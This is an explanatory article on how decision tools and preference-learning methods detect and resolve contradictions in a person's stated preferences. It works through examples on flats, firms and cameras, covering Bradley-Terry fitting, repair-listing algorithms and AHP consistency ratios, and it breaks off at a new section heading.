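# Asking a person to resolve conflicts among their own preferences

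## What a preference conflict is and what a system can do about it

Preference elicitation means asking people questions to find out what they want, usually so that another person or a piece of software can choose or advise on their behalf. A hospital might ask doctors which of two patients should get a kidney. A company that trains a chatbot asks raters which of two replies is better. Both questions ask for a comparison of two options, which is the most common format.

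People contradict themselves when they answer questions about their preferences. Chen and Liu (2026), in *Eliciting Von Neumann–Morgenstern utility from discrete choices with response error*, cite evidence that people are consistent in about 75–85% of their choices between risky options. A system can treat the contradictions as response error in a statistical model, or it can show the person the contradictory answers and ask what should change. Researchers in decision analysis, experimental economics, moral philosophy and machine learning have tried the second approach.

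### One cycle and the terms for it

Suppose someone looking for a flat compares three of them, two at a time. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

Each of these recorded answers is a *judgement*, as is a rating, a label or an assignment to a category such as "too expensive". A *standard* is a rule or model for checking judgements. The standard here is *transitivity*, which requires that anyone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. A *conflict* is a set of judgements that cannot all hold under the standard. Her three judgements form a conflict because she chose A over B and B over C, but C over A.

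Preferences can conflict even when ties are allowed. *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem as a Generalisation of Condorcet's Paradox* (2025) defines a cycle as a chain of "at least as good as" judgements that returns to its start and contains at least one strict preference. Someone who has judged every pair violates transitivity exactly when their judgements contain such a cycle. For example, a person who prefers A to B and B to C, but judges C and A equally good, has conflicting preferences.

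A conflict is *minimal* if removing any one of its judgements resolves it. The cycle is minimal because whichever judgement is removed, the other two fit a ranking. Without C over A, for example, they fit the ranking A, B, C. If she also prefers A to a fourth flat, D, the four judgements still conflict, but the set is not minimal, because removing the judgement about D leaves the cycle in place.

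A *repair* is a set of changes or withdrawals that makes the remaining judgements fit the standard. Withdrawing C over A gives the ranking A, B, C; withdrawing A over B gives B, C, A; and withdrawing B over C gives C, A, B. These repairs are equally small, but each puts a different flat first. Reversing one judgement leads to the same three rankings, and reversing two leads to the other three, so every ranking of the flats is at most two changes away. Nothing in the judgements favours one repair over another, so the choice has to come from her or from a default in the software.

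### Four things that look like a conflict

Her preferences are really in conflict only if she would stand by all three judgements at the same time and for the same purpose, and has a definite preference in each. A record can show a cycle even when none of these conditions is met.

The simplest case is a slip, where a person means to click on A but clicks on B. Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) checked for slips in *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*. Their participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive the only available kidney, in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and some pairs of patients appeared in every session. In the larger of two studies, a window popped up after each choice, named the patient about to get the kidney, and let the participant confirm or go back. Participants went back to change their choice in under 2% of trials, so slips that people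 notice at once seem rare, at least in this task. The window would not catch someone who had misread a patient's details and still believed the misreading.

Near-indifference is a bigger source of trouble. One of the repeated pairs compared a patient who would gain 25 years of life, had two elderly dependents and had waited five years with one who would gain 20 years, had one dependent and had waited seven. (They also differed in weight and in how much they could work afterwards.) On this pair and two other controversial ones, participants departed from their own usual choice 12–14% of the time, compared with 1% or less on the uncontroversial pairs. These departures took longer than the usual choices, in one case an average of 13.7 seconds against 9.1, so haste does not explain them. Boerstler and colleagues also estimated from each person's choices how much weight that person gave to each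 feature. Choices were less stable when the two patients' weighted scores were close (a rank correlation of 0.54 between stability and the gap in scores). Some of that correlation may be a product of the method, because the repeated pairs were among the choices used to estimate the weights.

A person may also waver because the difference between the options is hidden. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) distinguishes such comparisons from those that are hard because the options are close. A fluent reply with a misleading claim may be much worse than the alternative, yet a hurried reader will still choose each about half the time. An "equally good" button suits someone who is nearly indifferent, but the hurried reader needs more time or information.

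A conflict may also reflect a change of mind. Boerstler and colleagues imagine a doctor who one day wants medical resources spread equally across hospitals and the next day wants them to go wherever they treat the most patients. In their example nothing relevant has changed overnight, so it is unclear which policy the doctor prefers, if either. If the doctor had spent the evening reading about outcomes, the later judgement would replace the earlier one. Dates in the record help, but they do not show whether anything relevant changed between the two judgements.

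Finally, two judgements may belong to different circumstances. A man may prefer the train to the car when he travels alone, but the car when he has two children and their luggage with him. If the record holds only "train over car" and "car over train", the judgements seem to contradict each other because the record omits the circumstances. Liang (2016), in *Inference of Preference Heterogeneity from Choice Data*, asks whether an analyst can tell error from the deliberate use of several preferences from the choices alone, and proposes minimising both the number of preferences and the number of unexplained choices. This method needs a fair amount of data. For the three flats, one preference and one error explain the cycle about as well as two preferences and no error.

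### The standard may be what is wrong

Suppose now that the woman made no mistake and cares a good deal about every comparison. Flat A has the lowest rent, then B, then C. B has the shortest commute, then C, then A. C gets the most light, then A, then B. In each pair she picks the flat that is better on two of the three counts. She picks A over B for rent and light, B over C for rent and commute, and C over A for commute and light. Applying this one rule correctly produces the cycle. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) similarly explains cycles in human comparisons by noting that different attributes dominate different comparisons.

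Her preferences are in conflict if we assume transitivity, but a cycle is not contradictory without that assumption. *The Non-Orientable Topology of Condorcet's Paradox* (2026) illustrates this with rock-paper-scissors: rock beats scissors, scissors beat paper, and paper beats rock, yet nobody thinks the rules need fixing.

The usual argument for assuming transitivity is the money pump. If she has flat A and will pay a little to swap it for one she prefers, she will pay to swap A for C, C for B, and B for A, ending up with her original flat and less money. She could reply that she is renting only one flat, once. But whichever flat she takes, she prefers another, so she can't use her rule to decide where to live.

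Preferences can be transitive and still conflict under a stricter standard. Suppose an employer scores candidates from 0 to 2 on writing and on statistics, and checks judgements against a weighted sum of the two scores. One candidate has 2 and 0, another has 0 and 2, and a third has 1 and 1. A manager prefers each specialist to the all-rounder. These preferences contain no cycle, but no weights fit them, because the all-rounder's weighted sum is always halfway between the specialists' sums and so cannot be below both. The manager may think that being middling at both skills is of little use, in which case the employer should drop the weighted sum.

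### When nobody asks

The *Bradley–Terry model* turns comparisons into scores. Every option gets a score s, and the difference between two scores fixes the probability that the person prefers one option to the other:

```
P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s_A − s_B)))
```

According to Xing, this is the standard model in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which companies use to train chatbots on people's comparisons. To fit the model, a program looks for the scores that make the recorded judgements as probable as possible. This is equivalent to minimising the average *loss*. The loss on a judgement is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to that judgement.

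One can do this by hand for the cycle. The differences s_A − s_B, s_B − s_C and s_C − s_A add up to zero whatever the scores are, so making one judgement more probable makes at least one of the others less probable. The loss, ln(1 + exp(−d)) for a difference d, is convex, so its average over three differences that sum to zero is lowest when all three are zero. The best fit therefore gives A, B and C equal scores, and each judgement has a probability of 0.5 and a loss of ln 2, about 0.693.

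That is also the loss from guessing by coin toss. Someone who finds the three flats equally good and someone who repeats the same cycle of choices ten times with complete conviction both end up with equal scores, so the contradiction is not visible in the scores.

According to Xing, Bradley–Terry scores can reproduce a set of choice probabilities exactly only if the log odds sum to zero around every cycle of comparisons. The log odds of a comparison are the logarithm of the probability of one answer divided by the probability of the other. If the sum is not zero, the fit discards the cyclic part, at least when the log odds are small. This can change the ranking even when the majority preferences contain no cycle. In one of Xing's examples, people choose A over B about 60% of the time, A over C about 60% and B over C about 88%. Every majority agrees with the ranking A, B, C, yet the fitted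 scores put B above A. Richer models can store a cycle. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) describes one that scores pairs of options instead of single options, which preserves the cyclic information but does not determine which flat to rent.

*Error budgets* are another way to resolve conflicts without telling the person. The system keeps a set of all the preference models that fit the judgements so far, and each new judgement shrinks the set. *Cost-Adaptive Recourse Recommendation by Adaptive Preference Elicitation* (Nguyen, Nguyen and Nguyen, 2024) uses this method to advise people whom an algorithm has turned down, for a loan or a job, on what to change about their situation. The person says which of two courses of action they would rather take. If their judgements form a cycle, no model fits them all and the method can't continue. The remedy is to allow a fixed share of the judgements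 to be wrong, so a budget of 10% allows up to three errors in thirty judgements. The program then looks for a central estimate as far as possible from the edges of the set. The same calculation determines which judgements to ignore, and the person isn't told which ones.

Vayanos, Ye and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Active Preference Elicitation*, cap the total size of the errors instead of their number, because an inconsistent judgement is believable when the person only slightly prefers one option, but much less so when the preference is strong. They had in mind policy-makers who must allocate scarce housing to homeless people in Los Angeles. Applied to the flats, their method leads back to the Bradley–Terry result. She preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, so utility should fall at each step from A to B to C and back to A. But A's utility is the same at the start and the end, so any falls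 must be matched by equal rises, and those rises are the errors. Their total cannot exceed the cap, so the utilities of the best and worst flats can differ by no more than the cap. If the cap is small, the system treats the flats as almost equally good, however strongly she felt. Teso, Passerini and Viappiani (2016), in *Constructive Preference Elicitation by Setwise Max-margin Learning*, use a related method that penalises each violated judgement and minimises the total penalty.

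There is a reasonable case for averaging contradictions away. If most of them are slips and near-ties, averaging does little harm and spares people extra questions (surveys of this kind often stop at about ten comparisons to avoid tiring respondents). The case is weakest when someone firmly holds each of the conflicting judgements and a lot depends on the outcome.

### Asking instead

A system that asks goes through roughly these steps:

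1. Collect the judgements, preferably with their dates and circumstances.
2. Detect whether they conflict. Under transitivity this means searching for cycles. Under a weighted sum it means checking whether any weights satisfy every judgement.
3. Isolate a minimal conflict, so that the person has three judgements to look at and not thirty.
4. Show it on a *reconciliation screen*, the display that presents a conflict and the changes the person may make.
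5. Offer changes. Programs can compute the smallest repairs, or the screen can leave the person to find one.
6. Record what the person did, next to the original judgements, and check again. If she had also judged A over D and D over B, reversing A over B would set up a new cycle through D.

The person has more ways to respond than most people would think of at first:

| Response | What she might do with the cycle | Where that leaves the judgements |
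|---|---|---|
| Change one judgement | Reverse C over A | The ranking is A, B, C |
| Change several | Reverse A over B and B over C | The ranking is C, B, A |
| Withdraw one | Take back C over A without claiming the opposite | A over C now follows from the standard, though she never said it |
| Qualify one with a condition | Limit C over A to a job with a daily commute, when she works from home | No conflict for now; it returns if she has to commute |
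| Reject the standard | Say that counting wins is how she wants to compare flats | All three stand, and she needs another way to pick a flat |
| Leave the conflict | Accept that the three do not fit together | All three stand, marked as a known conflict |
| Postpone | Visit the flats again first | Nothing changes until she comes back |

Her recorded judgements stay the same whether she rejects transitivity as a standard or leaves the conflict unresolved. If she rejects transitivity, she denies that anything is wrong, whereas leaving the conflict means accepting that something is wrong and living with it.

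If she is nearly indifferent among the options, an "equally good" button resolves the conflict only if she calls all three comparisons ties. The conflict remains if she changes only C over A to a tie, or only two of the three judgements. If she doesn't consider all three ties, she has to withdraw one.

The choice of buttons also affects what people do. Experiments have measured how often people revise their judgements when they see a conflict, but these figures can be distorted by a *demand effect*, in which people change their answers to fit what they guess the questioner wants. A screen that shows three judgements under a warning suggests that one of them is a mistake. If the only buttons reverse or withdraw a judgement, the woman who counted wins cannot report that she meant all three. She will probably press one anyway, and the system will record a repair.

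## Multicriteria tools that list the smallest sets of statements to withdraw

Multicriteria decision analysis helps people choose among options that differ on several criteria, such as rent and light. Most of its methods need a weight for each criterion, but few people can say offhand that rent matters 0.55 and light 0.45. Many tools therefore ask for judgements about whole options and work out which weights would produce them. If no set of weights would produce all the judgements, they conflict. Some tools then list the smallest sets of judgements the person could withdraw to remove the conflict.

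### From judgements to weights

Suppose the standard is a weighted sum of two scores from 0 to 100, one for rent (cheaper flats score higher) and one for light. Let w be the weight on rent, so that 1 − w is the weight on light. The woman looking for a flat prefers one that scores 80 for rent and 20 for light, written (80, 20), to one at (40, 70). Under the standard this means:

```
80w + 20(1 − w) > 40w + 70(1 − w)
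```

This simplifies to 90w > 50, or w > 0.556. Her judgement has become a *constraint*, an inequality that the weights must satisfy. With more criteria the inequality has more terms, but it stays linear because each weight appears once, multiplied by the difference between the two options' scores. A direct remark about the criteria, such as "Rent matters at least as much as light", also becomes a constraint, in this case w ≥ 0.5.

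She makes three judgements in all. R favours the cheaper flat, and L1 and L2 favour the lighter one.

| Judgement | Preferred flat | Other flat | Weight on rent |
|---|---|---|---|
| R | (80, 20) | (40, 70) | above 0.556 |
| L1 | (30, 90) | (70, 60) | below 0.429 |
| L2 | (20, 80) | (50, 60) | below 0.4 |

L1 and L2 together allow any weight below 0.4, but no weight satisfies both of them and R. A search for cycles would miss this conflict because no flat appears in more than one judgement. The conflict can be found with linear programming, a standard technique for maximising or minimising a quantity under linear constraints, which can also show when no values satisfy all the constraints.

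She can withdraw R, or she can withdraw L1 and L2 together. Withdrawing only L1 achieves nothing, since L2 still contradicts R.

### Two ways to find the repairs

*Resolving inconsistencies among constraints on the parameters of an MCDA model* (Mousseau, Figueira and colleagues, 2002) gives two algorithms for finding the smallest sets of judgements to withdraw. Both assume that the person adds one judgement at a time and that the earlier ones were consistent with each other. Withdrawing the newest judgement therefore always resolves the conflict, and the algorithms find the alternatives.

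One algorithm gives every older judgement an on-off switch, y, which is 1 if the person withdraws the judgement and 0 if she keeps it. If R is the newest judgement, the program for the flats is:

```
minimise     y_L1 + y_L2
subject to   w ≥ 0.556
             w ≤ 0.429 + M · y_L1
             w ≤ 0.4 + M · y_L2
             0 ≤ w ≤ 1
             y_L1 and y_L2 are each 0 or 1
```

M is a large number. Turning a switch on adds M to the limit, which then no longer restricts anything. The program uses ≥ in place of the judgement's > because linear programs cannot handle strict inequalities. In practice, a tiny margin keeps the two sides from being equal. The solution has both switches on, so the repair is to withdraw L1 and L2.

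To look for another repair, the algorithm adds a *cut*, here y_L1 + y_L2 ≤ 1. The cut rules out the repair just found and any larger set that contains it. No other repair works for the flats, so the search ends. In a bigger problem, the algorithm would add a cut after each solution until no repairs remain or the next one exceeds a size limit. The person can raise the limit if she dislikes everything on the list.

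The other algorithm needs only linear programming. It sets R aside and finds the highest value w can take under the older judgements, which is 0.4. L2 is the *binding* constraint, the one that stops w from rising further. Since 0.4 is less than 0.556, any repair that keeps R has to include L2. Without L2, w can rise to 0.429, where L1 stops it. Without L1 as well, w can reach 1, so L1 and L2 together are a repair.

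With more than one weight, several constraints can bind at once, so the search branches. Mousseau and colleagues show this on an abstract example with two parameters, x1 and x2, in which the eighth constraint requires 0.6x1 + x2 to reach 55. The first seven constraints allow at most 52.857, and the second and third are binding. Dropping only the second raises the maximum to 54.348, and dropping only the third raises it to 53.225, both still below 55. Dropping the first and second raises it to 70, and dropping the second and third raises it to 57.18, so either pair is a repair. The algorithm tests all sets of one size before any larger set, so it finds smaller repairs first.

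Both algorithms also list repairs larger than the smallest, because a person may prefer giving up two judgements she considers unimportant to giving up one she considers important. The software cannot determine which judgements are important to her, so Mousseau and colleagues leave the choice to her. They also hope she will learn about her own preferences by comparing the repairs.

Collecting judgements one at a time affects what she sees. If she gives R last, she sees that it conflicts with both L1 and L2. If she gives R first and then L1, the tool interrupts immediately and offers to withdraw either R or L1. If she withdraws L1 and later gives L2, the tool interrupts again and offers to withdraw either R or L2. She may withdraw both L1 and L2 without learning that R conflicts with both.

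### What the person sees

The same article demonstrates the method on 39 firms, which a decision maker sorts on seven criteria into five categories, from C1 (high risk of failure) to C5 (low risk). The sorting method is ELECTRE TRI, in which a firm reaches a category if the criteria on which it meets that category's lower limit have a combined weight of at least a threshold, λ.

The decision maker has already said that criterion 3 matters at least as much as criterion 4 and that firm 1 belongs in C5, along with several other things. Now he adds that firm 31 belongs in C2, and no weights fit. The reason takes three lines:

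```
firm 1 reaches C5:          w4 + w5 + w6 ≥ λ
firm 31 stays below C3:     w1 + w3 + w5 + w6 + w7 < λ
so:                         w4 > w1 + w3 + w7
```

All weights are positive, so criterion 4 must outweigh criterion 3, contrary to what he said. Hardly anyone would spot this unaided.

Although the algorithms work with the inequalities, the decision maker should see the conflict in terms of his own judgements. The tool shows him three judgements, one of which he has to reconsider: that criterion 3 matters at least as much as criterion 4, that firm 1 belongs as high as C5, and that firm 31 belongs as low as C2. The conflict is minimal, so changing any one of them resolves it.

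He can relax a judgement instead of deleting it, which suits someone who was roughly right but too precise. In the demonstration he keeps the older judgements and changes "firm 31 belongs in C2" to "C2 or C3". The relaxed version still rules out C1, C4 and C5, whereas deleting the judgement would have allowed the model to put firm 31 in any category.

The tool can also explain results. The decision maker sees that the model allows firm 39 only in C4 and asks why C3 is impossible. The tool adds "firm 39 belongs in C3" as a hypothetical judgement, which causes a conflict. To resolve it, he would have to withdraw either the claim that criterion 2 matters at least as much as criterion 6 or the assignment of firm 1 to C5. Firm 1 was also part of the earlier conflict, so he may start to doubt its assignment.

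### Wider categories and degrees of confidence

With the 2002 algorithms, the person relaxes a judgement by hand after the program has listed what to delete. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2006), in *Dealing with inconsistent judgments in multiple criteria sorting models*, have the program propose the relaxations. If the person says a firm should go "at most in C2", the program also records the weaker constraints "at most in C3" and "at most in C4", which have no effect while the stronger one is in force. If a repair deletes "at most in C2", "at most in C3" takes effect. The 2002 algorithms can therefore find relaxations without modification.

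The size of a repair can therefore exceed the number of assignments it changes. In the article's example, the smallest repair widens five of the eleven assignments but counts as eight withdrawals, because two of the five are widened by more than one category.

The person can also say how confident she is in each judgement. She can be sure that a firm belongs no lower than C2 and much less sure that it belongs no higher. Mousseau, Dias and Figueira (2004), in an earlier report with the same title, describe one of two ways to use this information, a search that goes level by level. At first only the judgements with the lowest confidence have switches. When the program has found all the repairs among those, it gives switches to the next level. If she is very sure of R and unsure of L1 and L2, the repair that withdraws L1 and L2 comes first. A repair that withdrew twenty unsure judgements to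 keep R would also come first, which seems excessive.

Penalties avoid that by giving each withdrawn judgement a number based on its confidence level. The program then ranks repairs by total penalty, lowest first. If an unsure judgement has a penalty of 1 and a very sure one has a penalty of 3, withdrawing L1 and L2 gives a total of 2, and withdrawing R gives 3. If four unsure judgements opposed R, withdrawing them would give a total of 4, so withdrawing R would have the lower penalty.

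In the 2006 example the costs are 1, 2 and 3. At the stated confidence levels the smallest repair, with eight withdrawals, costs 12, and one with nine withdrawals costs 10. (The totals printed in the article are slightly different, but there too the smallest repair is not the cheapest.)

### How conflicts and repairs are related

The three judgements about flats contain two minimal conflicts, R with L1 and R with L2. A repair has to withdraw at least one judgement from every minimal conflict, because otherwise that conflict remains. This is also sufficient, since every conflict contains a minimal one. The person can therefore withdraw either R alone or both L1 and L2, and any other repair withdraws more than necessary. Computer scientists call a set that includes at least one judgement from every minimal conflict a *hitting set*.

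A reconciliation screen that shows a single minimal conflict can therefore mislead. If the person sees only R and L1 and has to say which is wrong, withdrawing L1 looks like a solution, but R still conflicts with L2. A list of repairs avoids this problem but doesn't explain why the judgements clash, so ideally the person would see both the conflicts and the repairs.

*Using a Segmenting Description approach in Multiple Criteria Decision Aiding* (Kadziński, Badura and Figueira, 2019) concentrates on explaining why judgements conflict. Its program eliminates one weight at a time by combining inequalities in pairs, and records which two inequalities each new one came from. If this produces an impossible inequality, the program uses the record to trace it back to the original judgements. However, the number of inequalities can grow extremely fast.

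In one example, a firm is choosing a sales manager. Candidates have scores for sales experience, international experience and human qualities. The chief executive considers candidates 6 and 9 equally good. They have the same international experience, but 6 has more sales experience and 9 has better human qualities, so they tie only if human qualities weigh about two thirds as much as sales experience. He also prefers candidate 8 to candidate 14, although 14 is better on both kinds of experience and only slightly worse on human qualities. This preference requires human qualities to weigh about five times as much as sales experience.

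In the example, he responds by dropping candidate 14 from his ranking. This resolves the conflict but also discards his judgement that 14 is better than candidate 7, which was not part of the conflict. People may find it natural to take back everything they said about an option, and a tool that treats each judgement separately would not offer this.

Programmers of product configurators have the same problem when a customer asks for a combination of features that no product has. Two algorithms from that field search faster. QuickXplain, which Ulrich Junker published in 2004, finds one minimal conflict by repeatedly splitting the list of requirements in half. If one half conflicts by itself, the program ignores the other half. If not, it finds which requirements from each half belong to the conflict. FastDiag, which Alexander Felfernig, Monika Schubert and Christoph Zehentner published in 2012,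 uses similar splitting to find a repair without computing any conflicts.

FastDiag needs the judgements in order of importance. It gives the same result as going through the list from the top and skipping every judgement that conflicts with those already kept. It withdraws L1 and L2 if R is at the top, and only R if R is at the bottom. So it never withdraws a judgement that could be restored without causing a conflict, but its repair may not be the one with the fewest withdrawals.

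QuickXplain's extra speed matters little for one person's answers. To find a conflict of three among thirty judgements, it needs at most about 26 consistency checks, compared with 30 for leaving out each judgement in turn. Among a thousand judgements, the figures are about 56 and 1,000. Mousseau and colleagues also note that problems of this kind are small and that both of their algorithms are fast enough for interactive use.

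### Repairs that cause new conflicts

*Dealing with inconsistencies in the representation of ordinal information* (Mayag, Grabisch and Labreuche, 2011) presents an interactive algorithm based on the fact that reversing a judgement can create a conflict, while withdrawing one never can. The algorithm checks judgements against a model that is more flexible than a weighted sum because it allows pairs of criteria to interact. For example, a camera's good resolution and good zoom may be worth more or less together than separately. The person compares imaginary options that are satisfactory on one or two criteria and neutral on the rest.

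Their illustration is a woman choosing a camera by resolution, price and zoom. Suppose she says that a camera with good resolution and a good price is no better than one with good resolution alone, and that one with good resolution and a good zoom is no better than one with a good zoom alone. She also says that a good price alone is better than nothing. These judgements contain no cycle, but they conflict. Write v(r), v(p) and v(z) for the values of resolution, price and zoom, and v(rp) and so on for pairs. Under this standard, the value of all three together is the sum of the pairs minus the sum of the single criteria. It also can't be lower than v(pz), since an extra merit never makes a camera worse. From this it follows that:

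```
v(rp) + v(rz) ≥ v(r) + v(p) + v(z)
```

Her first two judgements make the left side equal to v(r) + v(z), so v(p) cannot be above zero. That would mean a good price is worth nothing, which contradicts what she has just said.

Mayag and colleagues suggest that the person turn the strict preference into a tie or withdraw it, and they prove that neither change violates the standard anywhere else. Reversing the preference can create a new conflict. In one of their examples, a person ranks merit 2 above merit 4 and considers the two together no better than merit 2 alone. If she reverses the ranking, merit 4 alone becomes better than merits 2 and 4 together.

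The safe changes also give less information than a reversal would, and there can be many of them. If the judgements contain a cycle, the algorithm proposes a tie or a withdrawal for every strict preference in it. For the cycle of three flats, it proposes three changes, although withdrawing one preference would have been enough. The advantage is that the number of conflicts falls with each round.

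### Changing the standard, or tolerating the conflict

All these repairs take the standard as given. *Ordinal regression revisited* (Greco, Mousseau and Słowiński, 2008) lists three options for when no value function reproduces a person's ranking. She can revise the ranking or accept a function that comes close, or the analyst can make the function more flexible.

A more flexible standard would fit the judgements of the manager who preferred each specialist to the all-rounder. A weighted sum treats the step from 0 to 1 on a skill as worth the same as the step from 1 to 2. If the first step instead adds 0.1 and the second adds 0.4, each specialist scores 0.5 and the all-rounder 0.2, so the manager can keep both judgements. However, a sufficiently flexible standard fits almost any judgements, including ones made by mistake.

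Li, Zhang and Pedrycz (2024), in *An incremental preference elicitation-based approach to learning potentially non-monotonic preferences*, use a more flexible standard that lets value fall as well as rise along a criterion, so that a medium-sized flat can beat both a small and a large one. They point out that this may make conflicts rarer but can't eliminate them. After each answer, the program asks about the option whose category should be most informative. If an answer contradicts earlier ones, the program continues and, like that of Teso and colleagues, only keeps the total violation as small as possible.

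For the three judgements about flats, minimising the total shortfall in this way gives a weight on rent of about 0.429. The model then satisfies L1 exactly, contradicts L2 by 1.4 points and contradicts R by 11.4 points. None of the repair lists would contain this solution, because it overrules both R and L2 when withdrawing R alone would have been enough. It violates L2 slightly in order to reduce the violation of R. The woman might accept this compromise if she knew about it.

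### Are fewer withdrawals better?

Mousseau and colleagues list small repairs first because they assume that people consider less complex solutions first. They give no evidence for this assumption, but a statistical argument supports the ordering. Suppose each judgement has a 0.8 probability of being correct, in line with the consistency rates that Chen and Liu cite, and that errors are independent. The chance that R is wrong and L1 and L2 are right is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.8, or 0.128. The chance that L1 and L2 are wrong and R is right is 0.8 × 0.2 × 0.2, or 0.032. The smaller repair is therefore four times as likely to be correct.

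This depends on the judgements being equally reliable. If R is correct with a probability of 0.95 and L1 and L2 with 0.7 each, the chance that only R is wrong becomes 0.0245 and the chance that only L1 and L2 are wrong becomes 0.0855, so the larger repair is about three and a half times as likely to be the right one. Confidence levels are meant to capture such differences. The calculation suggests that the penalty for withdrawing a judgement should be the logarithm of the odds that it is correct, which gives 2.94 for R and 0.85 each for L1 and L2. People would have to be able to tell which of their judgements are reliable, which is difficult.

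Errors may not be independent either. If the woman misread the light scores, that one mistake could have produced both L1 and L2, and counting it as two makes the repair look less plausible than it is.

The count also depends on which questions the tool presents. Ten more comparisons like L1 would increase the larger repair from two withdrawals to twelve, while withdrawing R would still count as one. That is reasonable if each comparison provides new evidence of how much she values light. But if she answers them all by the same rule of thumb, they add little evidence, and the tool's choice of questions determines which repair is smallest.

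Finally, the number of statements she withdraws doesn't indicate which option will win. Suppose she is deciding between a flat at (90, 40) and one at (50, 80), which tie when w is 0.5. If she withdraws R, w is below 0.4 and the lighter flat wins. If she withdraws L1 and L2, w is above 0.556 and the cheaper flat wins. She would probably want to know this before choosing a repair, although she might then pick the one that gives the answer she hoped for.

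The demonstrations described here don't involve real users. The sorting of the 39 firms uses adapted data from a real banking application, but Mousseau and colleagues acknowledge that they made up the decision maker's answers afterwards. The chief executive who drops candidate 14 is also hypothetical, and Li and colleagues compare their ways of selecting questions in computational experiments. It remains unclear whether people read down a list of repairs or simply take the top one. If they take the top one, the order of the list determines the choice that Mousseau and colleagues wanted to leave to the person.

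## How AHP and MACBETH score inconsistency and propose new answers

The tools that list repairs use only a person's judgements about which option they prefer, or which category it belongs in. In the Analytic Hierarchy Process (AHP), which Thomas Saaty introduced in the 1970s, the person also judges how much better one option is than another. AHP computes weights even when these judgements conflict, along with a score for how badly they conflict. In MACBETH (Measuring Attractiveness by a Categorical Based Evaluation Technique), the person describes the size of each difference in words, and the method suggests specific changes when the judgements conflict.

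### From ratios to a score

In AHP a person says how many times better one option is than another, usually on a scale from 1 (equally good) to 9. Suppose the woman looking for a flat now says that A is 3 times as good as B, B is 3 times as good as C, and A is 3 times as good as C. These judgements fit the ranking A, B, C, so they satisfy transitivity. AHP has a stricter standard, under which ratios must multiply, so A should be 3 × 3 = 9 times as good as C.

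The program puts her judgements in a *comparison matrix* and fills in the reciprocals itself:

```
        A      B      C
A       1      3      3
B      1/3     1      3
C      1/3    1/3     1
```

If her ratios were consistent, each would equal the weight of the row's option divided by the weight of the column's option. Multiplying each entry in A's row by its column's weight would then give A's weight, so the three products would add up to 3 times A's weight. With n options, the products in each row would add up to n times the weight of that row's option.

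No weights achieve this when the judgements conflict. AHP instead uses the weights for which every row adds up to the same multiple of its own option's weight. This multiple is the *principal eigenvalue*, λ, which equals n for consistent judgements and exceeds n for all others. Her weights come to 0.584, 0.281 and 0.135, and λ is 3.136. Two more steps turn λ into a score:

```
consistency index   CI = (λ − n) / (n − 1) = 0.136 / 2   = 0.068
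consistency ratio   CR = CI / RI           = 0.068 / 0.58 = 0.117
```

RI, the random index, is the average CI of matrices filled in at random. It is 0.58 for three options and 1.12 for five. By convention a CR below 0.10 is acceptable. Hers is higher, so the program asks her to reconsider.

The threshold has little justification. Ishizaka and Antoniades call it arbitrary in *Are inconsistent decision better?*, and *Classifying Inconsistency in AHP Pairwise Comparison Matrices Using Machine Learning* (2025) objects to random matrices as a benchmark because nobody who is thinking about a choice answers at random. BPMSG's *Improving AHP consistency*, an advice page from the developer of an AHP program, flags the judgements that fit worst but also tells users that in practice they can accept a CR of up to 0.20, depending on the project. The woman's judgements would pass under that limit.

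How often people exceed the threshold depends on what they are comparing. Bozóki, Dezső and colleagues (2013), in *Analysis of pairwise comparison matrices*, had 227 students compare summer houses by how much they liked them and countries on an imaginary map by size. The average CR for the houses was 0.09 with four options, 0.10 with six and 0.13 with eight. For the maps it ranged from 0.007 to 0.014. The same students did both tasks, so general carelessness can't explain the gap. They could see the countries' sizes on the map, but had nothing to measure when judging whether they liked one house "twice as much" as another. A method with a threshold of 0.10 will therefore often interrupt people during preference elicitation, because it deals with matters of taste.

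### What the score leaves open

With three options, λ depends on a single number, q, which measures how far the third ratio is from the product of the other two:

```
q = (A over B) × (B over C) / (A over C)
λ = 1 + q^(1/3) + q^(−1/3)
```

The judgements are consistent when q is 1. Hers give 3 × 3 / 3 = 3. She can bring q closer to 1 by changing any of the three judgements:

| Change | q | CR | Weights of A, B, C |
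|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3 | 0.117 | 0.58, 0.28, 0.14 |
| A over C from 3 to 4 | 2.25 | 0.063 | 0.61, 0.27, 0.12 |
| A over B from 3 to 2 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.53, 0.33, 0.14 |
| B over C from 3 to 2 | 2 | 0.046 | 0.59, 0.25, 0.16 |
| A over C from 3 to 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.69, 0.23, 0.08 |
| A over B from 3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.43, 0.43, 0.14 |
| B over C from 3 to 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.60, 0.20, 0.20 |

She cannot tell from the CR which judgement is wrong, because the CR depends only on q, which is calculated from all three. Lowering A over B or B over C from 3 to 2 gives a better score than raising A over C to 4, but only because it is a larger proportional change.

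Each of the one-point changes lowers her consistency ratio below 0.10 but leaves some conflict. For example, if she changes her answer to say that A is 4 times C, her other two judgements still imply that A is 9 times C. The program then stops asking, although the three ways of removing the conflict completely give very different results for the flats. In one A is far ahead, in another A and B tie, and in the third B and C tie.

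With more options, a low average can hide one severe conflict. *Interactive consistency correction in the analytic hierarchy process to preserve ranks* (Ishizaka and Siraj, 2020) gives an example with five options, a to e, and a CR of 0.07. The person says that b is twice as good as a, that b and e are equally good, and that a is 4 times as good as e. The first two judgements imply that a is half as good as e, so the third is off by a factor of 8. The three judgements also violate transitivity, yet the program accepts them without a warning.

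AHP weights a at 0.341 and b at 0.313, so a comes first although the person said that b was twice as good. If she drops e from the list, b comes first. Carlos Bana e Costa and Jean-Claude Vansnick, who developed MACBETH, consider it unacceptable for weights to contradict a stated preference. They blame the eigenvalue method, while Ishizaka and Siraj blame the conflict among the judgements. Ishizaka and Siraj are right in this example, because no ranking of a, b and e agrees with all three judgements.

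A different formula for the overall score would still produce a single number for the whole matrix. Many such formulas exist, and Brunelli (2011) proves in *Some Advances in Mathematical Models for Preference Relations* that some of them are equivalent to each other.

### Pointing to the trouble

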